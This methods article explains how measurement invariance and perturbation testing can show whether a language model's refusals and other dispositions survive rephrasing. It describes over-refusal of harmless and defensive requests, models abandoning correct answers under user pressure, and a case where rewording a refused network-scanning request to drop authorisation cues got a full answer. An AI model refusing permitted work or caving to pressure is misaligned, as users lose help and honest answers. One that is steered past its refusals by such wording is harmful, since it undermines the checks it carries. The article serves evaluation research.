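# Measurement invariance methods for testing whether a language model's behaviour survives rephrasing

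## What it means for a measurement to survive rephrasing

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if two people with the same amount of whatever the test measures have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists and educational testers developed methods for checking this, mostly to find out whether exams and questionnaires work the same way for women and men, or for speakers of different languages. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, with different wordings of a prompt in place of the groups.

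A model's behaviour can depend on wording that barely changes the request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a student cyber-defence competition. A student asked Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for help with a program that would scan every web app on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The student wrote that it was for a competition try-out, "to train our cyber athletes", and the model refused. The researchers then rewrote the request, calling the try-out a "challenge" and giving the reason as "to enhance our skills", and the model gave a complete answer.

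A single flip like this has several possible explanations. Most systems generate answers with some randomness, so the model might have answered the original request on a second try. The rewrite may have changed the meaning, because it was meant to remove signs that the activity was authorised, and authorisation is arguably part of the request. The new wording may have made the model less cautious in general, so that it would have complied more readily with any request phrased that way. Or something in the original wording may have mattered only for this request.

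Averaging over many requests only partly isolates the effect of wording. Among requests that mentioned authorisation, rewriting cut the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. But Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the refused prompts, and if only those got a second try, chance alone would lower the rate, because some refusals would become answers but no answers could become refusals. Their headline figure, that prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, comes from comparing different requests that students wrote, so it mixes the effects of wording and content.

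An overall refusal rate can also hide sensitivity to rephrasing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, meant to be harmless and grouped into sets of close paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two small open models, each refused about 4.7% of them. Yet on an index that compares every refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones, 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The index combines several internal signals rather than simply counting how often a paraphrase changes the decision, but the two models clearly differ in a way that their refusal rates do not show.

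### Items, respondents and wordings

An item is one question, request or scenario that a tester gives to a model and scores. The respondent is the unit that answers, usually one model. A wording condition is one fixed choice of phrasing and format for a whole set of items. For example, forty requests written as blunt commands are one condition, and the same forty written as polite questions are another. The password case has only one item, one respondent and two wordings, so it can show that an answer changed but not why.

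A latent trait is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that testers infer from the answers to many items. For a safety test, the trait would be a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show how this looks in practice. They treat 192 models as test-takers, the prompts of eight safety benchmarks as items, and safe answers as correct ones. The probability that a model answers an item safely is

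$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates models near that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

This equation requires a tester to decide which trait the items share, though not to assume that the model has a human-like character. The tester's choice of trait can be wrong. Across the eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor described the models poorly and three described them much better: refusal strictness, truthfulness and caution about harm in context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. A tester who put all these items on a single "safety" scale and then compared wordings would be matching models on a quantity that the data do not support.

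### Meredith's definition, and how it carries over

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh in 1989. Let X be the answers to the items, W the latent trait, and V any variable that sorts respondents into groups. The test is invariant with respect to V if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w) \quad \text{for all } x, w, v$$

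where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words: once the trait level is known, the group adds no information about how the respondent will answer.

Invariance allows groups to differ on the trait itself, and Meredith assumes that they do, but it rules out differences in answers that the trait cannot account for. Meredith illustrated this with twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. A factor model fitted fully satisfactorily only when it let the sexes differ in parts of the scores that the shared factors did not explain, so a woman and a man with the same underlying abilities could expect different results on some of the tests. The definition covers the spread of the answers as well as their average. Meredith's concern here was fairness, since applicants with equal qualifications have unequal chances if the test is noisier for one group. A rewording that makes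 a model's score more erratic therefore violates invariance even if the average stays the same.

Meredith expected V to stand for things like sex, race or age, but added that its precise nature is "immaterial". *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* explains that, under invariance, V affects the answers only through the trait, whatever V is. So V can be the wording condition, with models in place of people and wordings in place of groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate the definition with language models as the things measured. A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, goes further and treats prompt configurations as the groups.

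The analogy is good but not perfect. A person usually belongs to only one of the groups being compared, whereas the same model can answer under every wording. This is mostly an advantage because each model can be compared with itself, but the analysis has to account for its answers not being independent. According to the dissertation, a prompt configuration can also change the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model at the same time, which a demographic variable normally does not.

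The respondents pose a larger problem. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether one model counts as an individual or as a population whose members are its runs or assigned personas. Models are also not a random sample of any population. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many of them derived from a few pre-trained models, so the number of respondents in a study can greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence.

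A finding of invariance applies only to the wordings tested. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between the sexes but no longer invariant once the tester also splits them by age. Similarly, a measurement that is invariant between blunt and polite requests may not be invariant for requests inside a role-play.

### Stable measurement is not stable behaviour

A test can be invariant across wordings even if a model's behaviour changes between them, a distinction that matters for safety. If a wording makes a model less cautious on every item alike, refusals fall, perhaps by a lot, but the measurement model can still hold because the lower scores correctly reflect less caution. Invariance can also fail when the total number of refusals is the same under two wordings, if the model becomes more likely to refuse some items and less likely to refuse others.

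Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate the two kinds of change, but for languages instead of rewordings. They model refusals using four terms: each language model's general safety, the change in that model's safety in a given language, a shift common to all prompts in that language, and a remainder specific to one prompt in one language. Only the remainder counts as a fault in an individual item. Attempts to elicit harmful answers from the Grok models succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and in the fitted model at least part of that gap comes from the models' own level of safety in each language.

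A shift that affects every item alike can be described as a change in the respondents or as a change in the difficulty of all the items. The answers alone cannot determine which description is right, so the choice is partly a matter of convention. Analysts handle this by assuming that some items, called anchors, work the same way in every condition. The distinction may not matter much for a decision about deployment, because a model that becomes reckless under a common phrasing is a problem either way. Invariance is what justifies interpreting a difference in scores as a difference in disposition.

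### Reliability, invariance and validity

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, describe reliability as stable and consistent results across multiple measurements. Anyone reporting reliability also has to specify which conditions change between measurements. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model. It calls the choice of which other prompts should count as equally acceptable "a substantive decision, not a technical one".

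Invariance is about whether the score means the same thing under each wording. Validity is about whether it measures what it claims to. Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Any of the three can hold while another fails, as in these invented examples:

- Reliable but not invariant: a model repeats its answers exactly on every run, but under one wording it refuses five of forty requests that its general level of caution would not lead anyone to expect.
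- Invariant but not reliable: a two-item test depends on caution in the same way under every wording, and its scores are still mostly noise because two items are too few.
- Reliable and invariant but not valid: a script counts any answer containing "sorry" as a refusal, and so measures, very steadily, how often models apologise.
- Valid under one wording but not invariant: in plain English a test tracks caution, while in dense legal prose the same items mostly track reading ability.

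Real data show similar gaps. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models. Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient that rises as items correlate more strongly, sometimes looked acceptable. Yet the expected five-factor structure was absent, and the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

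*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.978 for the scores of 24 models on 37 alignment-related behaviours. This is strong evidence that models scoring high on one behaviour tend to score high on the others. But because alpha here compares behaviours rather than wordings, it doesn't show whether the scores would survive rephrasing.

Answers to two wordings of a questionnaire can correlate almost perfectly even when the score changes, because a correlation is unaffected by a change that moves all the answers by the same amount. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to official and paraphrased versions of a 62-item political questionnaire and found correlations from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. But the paraphrasing changed the size of some models' apparent shifts between languages, and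 occasionally the direction.

### The tools, and how little direct work exists

Reliability coefficients estimate what share of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models rather than wording, choice of items, judge or chance. Confirmatory factor analysis fits a model of how each item depends on the trait under each wording and tests whether that dependence is the same across wordings. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis matches respondents on the trait and checks whether they answer individual items differently in different conditions. The last two methods address the same definition. *Scale length does matter* explains that factor analysts usually test the whole set of items at once, while users of item response models, such as the equation for θ above, usually test one item at a time.

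A direct application to the password case would need data on refusals or some other disposition, rewordings of the same requests, a model of the latent trait, and enough respondents to estimate it. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this. The Washington dissertation has the rewordings and the trait model, but its data are task performance scores from five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations. Those scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks shifted in difficulty differently from the rest. Zhang and colleagues have refusals and 1.9 million responses, but they compare translations, and some of their most extreme items were bad translations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response per model and item, so their data can't isolate the effect of wording. Anonto and colleagues have paraphrases and refusals but don't model a latent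 trait.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from questionnaires. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality inventories to 13 small open models. For a substantial share of items, prompt changes that preserved meaning explained more of the variation in answers than the assigned personas did. This result may not hold for larger models facing harmful requests. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) addresses something closer to dispositions, dividing the variation in measured preferences into a part due to the model and a part due to the instrument.

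Reliability coefficients for safety scores are even rarer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) computed one for a composite of several safety benchmarks and got 0.251, where 1 is perfect. With only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be anywhere from useless to very good.

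## Perturbation tests: changing the wording and counting what changes

Most of the evidence on how language models react to rephrasing comes from perturbation tests, in which a tester changes the prompt, runs it again, and reports how much the answers or scores change. The test can be run on a single model and doesn't require a theory of what trait lies behind the answers.

### The usual procedure

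The tester prepares variants of each item by hand, from templates, or by asking another language model for paraphrases. After checking that the variants still mean the same thing, the tester runs the model under test on every version, scores all the answers by the same rule and compares them.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a perturbation test to study one disposition, whether a model attends first to a living being or to an object when both are at risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 scenarios under instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two options. Two judge models then checked each rewrite for equivalent meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected, which left 262. They found no statistically reliable shift in the four models they tested on these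 rewrites. The filter may make the test milder than it looks, since judges are probably more likely to reject the rewrites that differ most from the original.

Testers differ on what counts as a variant. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants, one of which adds three solved examples to the prompt. The examples give the model extra information, so adding them is a bigger change than rephrasing.

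### Flips and their direction

In an invented example, a tester gives two models 100 scenarios, first worded bluntly and then politely, and records refusals. Each model changes its answer on ten scenarios.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, then answered | 5 | 10 |
| Answered, then refused | 5 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Change in refusal rate | 0 points | −10 points |
| McNemar's exact test | p = 1 | p = 0.002 |

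The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes, and it is the same for both models. McNemar's test looks at the direction of the flips. If the new wording has no overall effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the flips should behave like coin tosses. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right)$$

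For model B, p is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The formula uses only the items that flipped. With five flips or fewer, p can't fall below 0.0625, so a small test can miss the usual 0.05 threshold even when every flip goes the same way.

Rewording may still affect model A despite the p-value of 1. Its ten flips might be random, or the polite wording might reliably make the model answer in five scenarios it had refused and refuse in five it had answered, which would violate invariance. Model B's fall in refusals doesn't necessarily violate invariance, since the model may have become less cautious in every scenario.

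In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) mistook high p-values from McNemar's test for evidence of invariance. They gave 24 models 108 short logic questions in four versions: the original, one with added definitions, one with invented names for the shapes, and one with the question negated. They ran the test on pairs of versions whose accuracies did not already differ clearly. Every p-value was above 0.1, and they concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly invariant. They chose the test because a model can get half the questions right in each of two versions without getting the same question right in both. But McNemar's test only compares the number of answers that change from right to wrong with the number that change from wrong to right. In their example, with 108 questions, there would be 54 of each, and the test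 would give p = 1. A high p-value also doesn't rule out a difference in accuracy. GPT-4 scored 76.2% on the version with definitions and 68.8% on the one with invented names, and they counted this as invariance.

When a test uses more than two wordings, testers often report the share of items on which the answers are not all the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared multiple-choice questions with five paraphrases each, and models gave at least two different answers in 15% to 30% of cases. This share rises with the number of wordings, so flip rates from studies that used different numbers of wordings are not comparable. For example, if a model strays from its usual yes-or-no answer 5% of the time, independently under each wording, then two wordings will disagree on 9.5% of items, six on 26% and twelve on 46%.

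*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting strict accuracy (the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every paraphrase), average accuracy across paraphrases, and the share of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one paraphrase. Strict accuracy carries over well to safety, where it would be the share of scenarios that the model handles safely under every paraphrase of the request. However, it falls as the tester adds paraphrases.

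### Agreement beyond chance, and spread

Two wordings can agree on most items simply because one answer is so common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that agree, and P_e is the share that would be expected to agree if answers were drawn at random in their overall proportions. With two possible answers, P_e is the sum of their squared proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

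The correction matters because the same flip rate can correspond to very different values of kappa. Model A's flip rate is 10%. If it refuses 50 of the 100 scenarios under each wording, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If it refuses only five under each wording, with no scenario refused under both, P_e is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. A model that refused five scenarios at random under each wording would have about the same raw agreement as in this second case. Because refusals of harmless requests are usually rare, raw agreement can make them look much more stable than they are.

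Best-to-worst spread is the gap between the highest and lowest score across wordings. According to *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread in 2023 to measure sensitivity to superficial features of prompt design, and showed that formatting alone substantially affects performance. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt templates in open models.

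A spread is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on the two most extreme wordings, and some of it is due to chance. If a model refused each of 100 scenarios with probability one half, the highest and lowest refusal rates across twelve runs of the same prompt would differ by about 16 points on average. The top wording may not stay on top either. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the best-scoring prompt frequently changes with the evaluation conditions. A small spread can also hide many flips, as it does for Model A, whose spread is zero.

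When the purpose is to compare models, their ranking may matter more than their exact scores. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models invent alien creatures, tests five rewordings of its prompt. It reports a rank correlation, which measures how well the models keep their order, and a mean absolute difference, which measures how far their scores move.

### What large and small tests have found

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) collected about 250 million perturbed prompts and the models' outputs in *DOVE*. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied the labels on the options, the separators between them, the order of the options, the phrasing of the instruction, and whether the prompt included five solved examples. The combinations give more than 6,500 versions of each question. The models were small open ones from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, but the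 work still took about 5,000 GPU hours and would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service.

The accuracy of OLMo on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Rephrasing is probably not the main cause of this range, because one of the orderings of the answer options puts the correct answer first, which would greatly raise the score of a model that tends to choose the first option. When Habba and colleagues varied only the phrasing of the instruction and averaged over everything else, Mistral's accuracy changed by 8 points. The ranges narrowed when the prompt included solved examples, but often stayed above 20 points. Some questions were answered correctly under every version of the prompt, and others incorrectly under every version. These results concern ability, not disposition. The dataset records each answer and its score, and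 PrismEval later reanalysed it.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that comes closer to measuring dispositions. Its scenarios describe a self-driving car with failed brakes that must spare one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of the prompt and ran them on Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages. In 75.9% of samples, at least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice. Coin tosses would reach that level 37.5% of the time. Pairs of paraphrases agreed 81% of the time, and kappa was 0.56, which is moderate by the usual convention. The larger model was more consistent. The temperature was set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so most of the disagreement should come from the paraphrases. The paper describes the outputs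 as "relatively consistent", which may be fair for a survey of moral preferences, but the result would be poor for a system that had to make such choices.

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-validated paraphrases. The models had to answer yes, no or neither. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that alignment and reasoning design matter more than model size, but the five models differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't really show which matters more.

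### Estimating the whole distribution of scores

A tester who wants to know the typical score, or a bad one, needs many wordings, and running every item under 100 templates costs 100 times as much as running it under one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to avoid most of that cost. For a single language model, the method assumes that

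$$P(\text{item } j \text{ correct under template } i) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

where θ now stands for how favourable a template is, β for how hard an item is, and σ is again the logistic function. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in the place of test-takers. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a small share of the template–item pairs, chosen so that every template and every item comes up about equally often.
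2. Estimate the θs and βs from those results. More elaborate versions predict a template's θ from its text.
3. For each template, combine the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the items that the tester skipped. This gives an estimated score.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other percentile.

PromptEval accurately estimated performance percentiles over 100 templates on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using only as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs. Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the low end for a user who knows nothing about prompting. The low end matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Two hundred evaluations were enough for a good estimate of the median, while extreme percentiles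 usually needed more.

The equation has no term for a template that affects some items more than others, so each template shifts all items by the same amount on the scale of θ. Wherever PromptEval predicts an answer instead of observing it, the prediction relies on this assumption, which a test of invariance has to check.

Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates each. Averaged over all subjects, scores varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under all of them. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. Templates that worked well for one model did not consistently work well for another, so a tester can't make a comparison fair by finding one good template.

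Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, make no assumption about individual items. They treat the score under a randomly drawn prompt as a random variable, and estimate its mean and variance from a sample of prompts. The sample is large enough if, for both quantities,

$$P\big(|\hat{\mu} - \mu| > \varepsilon\big) < \delta$$

where μ is the value over all acceptable prompts and μ̂ is the estimate from the sample. They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, meaning an error of at most one point with 90% confidence. To find the sample size, the tester runs a fairly cheap reference model on many prompts (100 in their study) and treats the result as the truth. The tester then looks for the smallest subsample that comes close enough often enough, and gives every other model that number of prompts.

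Lior and colleagues tried this on five models at or near the frontier in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMLU, mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. The standard deviation across prompts was below one percentage point for the steadiest models and between five and six for the least steady. The largest variance on any of the three benchmarks was 0.0051, so the recommended error margin of 0.01 on the variance rules out almost nothing, and in practice the guarantee covers only the mean. Measuring the instability itself would require a much tighter margin. The variance is also a single total, which an analysis of variance components can divide among its sources.

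The method works with any scoring rule, including grades for free text. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) used it for literary and linguistic analysis, with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A score can change with the wording because the model's answer changed or because the scoring rule failed to recognise the same answer in a new form. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and take the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. Other tests use fixed rules to extract the answer from the text the model writes.

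Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring of this kind accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the response. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.005.

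The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues computed the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order. Their main comparison for the multiple-choice benchmarks overstates the judge's advantage because it uses four models under rigid scoring and seven under the judge. The middle column below keeps the models the same.

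| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The improvement is large even on the fair comparison, but the order of those four models is still quite unsettled on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation is 0.50. MATH is a helpful control because its rule-based scorer already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the judge made hardly any difference there. So a tester may not need a judge model if the scoring rule accepts the same answer in different forms.

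Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Kappa across templates ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the benchmark, and they conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Their own figures suggest a weaker conclusion, since all 12 templates gave the same result on only 73% of the questions overall, and on 52% for GPQA Diamond. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, correctness depended on the template for 14% of the sampled questions, though the model's total score barely moved. Better scoring removed most of the instability in total scores, but much of it remained in individual questions.

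Liu and Meng (2026) report contrary evidence in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They gave five compact models 150 queries with five variants each. For the queries that asked for only a label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose, even at temperature zero. Only about 22% of the replies contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word, and about 78% were entirely outside the set of permitted answers.

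A judge model might mark some of those replies correct, since prose can express the right answer in other words. That is appropriate if the tester only wants to know which answer the model would choose. But if another program has to read the output, losing the required format is a failure, and lenient grading would hide it.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), measured changes in format and changes in decision separately. They had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON 98.6% of the time under the original prompt, but only about 31% of the time under two of the three paraphrases. The category it chose still matched its choice under the original prompt for about 95% of the items.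 Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern. In five other models, both the format and the decision stayed fairly stable, while in OLMo-3-7B both were unstable. In a refusal test, a script that looks for fixed phrases could easily count a change of format as a change of decision.

### Repeated runs and the choice of variants

Maiti and Chowdhury also ran each prompt three times, a step many perturbation tests omit. Mistral-7B gave the same category in all three runs of the original prompt for 95.2% of items, and its agreement between the original and the paraphrases was 91% to 93%. Some of the apparent wording effect was therefore variation between runs. OLMo-3-7B's agreement with the paraphrases was only 20% to 35%, but its answers were consistent across repeated runs of the same prompt just 34% of the time, so its low agreement is weak evidence about wording.

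Repeated runs can show whether model A's ten flips were random. If the model refuses a scenario in every blunt run and in no polite run, chance is not a plausible explanation. But repeated runs don't show whether a reliable change is specific to that scenario or part of a general drop in caution. To determine that, the tester needs to know how much the model's overall caution changed and how much that change should have affected this scenario.

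A perturbation test is still the right place to start for many practical purposes. A company about to deploy one model can run a few hundred requests in several phrasings within a day. If the model refuses far fewer dangerous requests under one phrasing, that is enough to show the company that the refusals depend on wording. Latent-trait methods usually need results from many models, and they can go wrong in ways that a simple count can't.

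But the count depends on which variants the tester chooses. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often small models abandon what they know under pressure from the user, first with a standard script and then with 12 new pressure messages by two independent authors. With the new messages, the rate was on average 13 points lower for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 points lower for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 points lower for a distilled DeepSeek model. A tester who used only the standard script would have judged all three models much more pliable than they appeared under the other wordings. For Qwen, the rates for individual messages ranged from 22 points below the standard script's rate to 8 points above it. The samples were small, at 23 to 37 usable questions per model, but each author's messages lowered the average rate for every model.

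## Designing the study: wordings, items, models and scoring

A tester should settle the wordings, items, models and scoring before running any model, because statistics usually can't repair a bad choice afterwards.

### Which rephrasings count as the same request

Admissible rephrasings are wordings that the tester is willing to treat as interchangeable. In a safety scenario, the task, facts, stakes and answer options must stay fixed, while the grammar, tone, order of information and layout may vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a similar list for evaluation prompts, whose variants should share the task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Telling the model to think step by step changes the level of reasoning, so it creates a different test rather than a rephrasing.

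*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) gives a good example of an explicit rule for rewording. It used one language model to label tasks as exposed to automation or not, and another to reword the instructions three times. The rewordings kept every field name, permitted value, numeric threshold and consistency rule, but changed the words, sentence structure and section order. The new labels matched the original ones for 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks.

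The features of a prompt that may vary between wordings depend on the disposition being tested. Politeness doesn't affect whether a request is dangerous, but in a test of flattery, how confident the user sounds may be part of what is being studied. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a paraphrase that adds a criterion to a rubric is "a different instrument, not a different prompt". Rewordings that ought to change the answer, such as those that reveal a harmful purpose, belong in a separate set.

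Paraphrases can differ too little or too much from the original wording. Ten variants that differ by a comma will probably get much the same answers, so the model will look stable whether or not it is. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a model that correctly responds to the change will look unstable. The change in meaning can be very small. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asked which two terms describe weather, and the paraphrase turned the answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question had asked for two terms.

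### Checking equivalence

*Same Question, Different Answers* describes a procedure that guards against both mistakes:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, with a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual.
2. A filter drops any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, relative to the shorter of the two.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that both versions ask for exactly the same information. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks that each version implies the other.

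People who reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed with the procedure in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers then repeated the analysis on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. They conclude that loose paraphrases don't explain the instability they found. That holds for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, whose result on the original question differed from its majority result across the paraphrases for 13.7% of questions before the stricter check and 13.1% after it. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These differences amount to only about a dozen questions, but they suggest that equivalence checks matter more as models get steadier, because faulty paraphrases then account for more of the apparent instability.

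Automatic similarity scores are useful mainly as a first filter, because adding a "not" can change what a request asks for while barely changing its wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the prompt variants had an average similarity of 0.93 on a standard measure, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Annotators also rated whether the variants required the same task, which is what a tester needs to know, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable.

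People should check the paraphrases before the model is tested, or the tester may be tempted to discard those that give awkward results. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 pairs of instructions before anyone had run an agent on them. By majority vote, 98.8% of the pairs had the same meaning, but the annotators were unanimous on only 88.1%. The researchers reviewed the 39 split votes and found nine flawed paraphrases, most of which had passed the majority vote. Eight were ambiguous about which object they meant, and one had replaced "fork" with "tine".

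### AUGMENT as a worked case

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUGMENT, which replaces free paraphrasing with five defined changes: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each write up to five versions of a sentence. A version is acceptable if it makes only the requested change, keeps the meaning, and sounds like something a real user would write.

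Two annotators independently judged 4,452 of these paraphrases, and a third broke ties. The first two agreed well about formal style (kappa 0.75 to 0.79) but poorly about synonyms (0.16 to 0.23). Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

Because human checking is expensive, Chataigner and colleagues also built automatic filters. Grammar tools and classifiers check the type of change, a sentence-similarity score checks the meaning, and a small language model checks that the paraphrase isn't much less probable than the original. Annotators judged 93% of the formal paraphrases that passed the filters to be valid, but only 67% of the synonym paraphrases and 43% of the voice changes. These figures may be too high, because the researchers tuned the filters on the same annotations. The naturalness check also worked badly for African American English, perhaps because the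 small language model was biased against the dialect.

The researchers then tested nine models on MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, rewording only the question in MMLU and only the background story in BBQ. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by an average of 0.1% in relative terms, but it rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. An average over mixed paraphrases would have hidden these differences. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by almost 12% with voice changes. The cause is unclear because more than half of the voice changes that pass the filters may be faulty.

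AUGMENT can also hide instability because it keeps the original sentence when no reworded version passes the filters. Some of the "reworded" items are therefore unchanged. A tester should report how often this happens or leave those items out.

### Crossing wordings with items and models

In a crossed design, every model answers every item several times under each wording. The table below gives invented counts of refusals in five runs.

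| Model | Item | Blunt | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Picking a lock | 5 | 3 |
| A | Medication dose | 4 | 2 |
| A | Password recovery | 3 | 1 |
| B | Picking a lock | 3 | 3 |
| B | Medication dose | 1 | 4 |
| B | Password recovery | 5 | 2 |

Different averages from this table estimate different things:

- **Each model, over everything else:** its general tendency to refuse. Both models refuse 60% of the time.
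- **Each item, over everything else:** how readily that item leads to a refusal. The lock item gets 70%, the other two 55%.
- **Each wording, over everything else:** the general effect of the wording. Blunt requests get 70% refusals, polite ones 50%.
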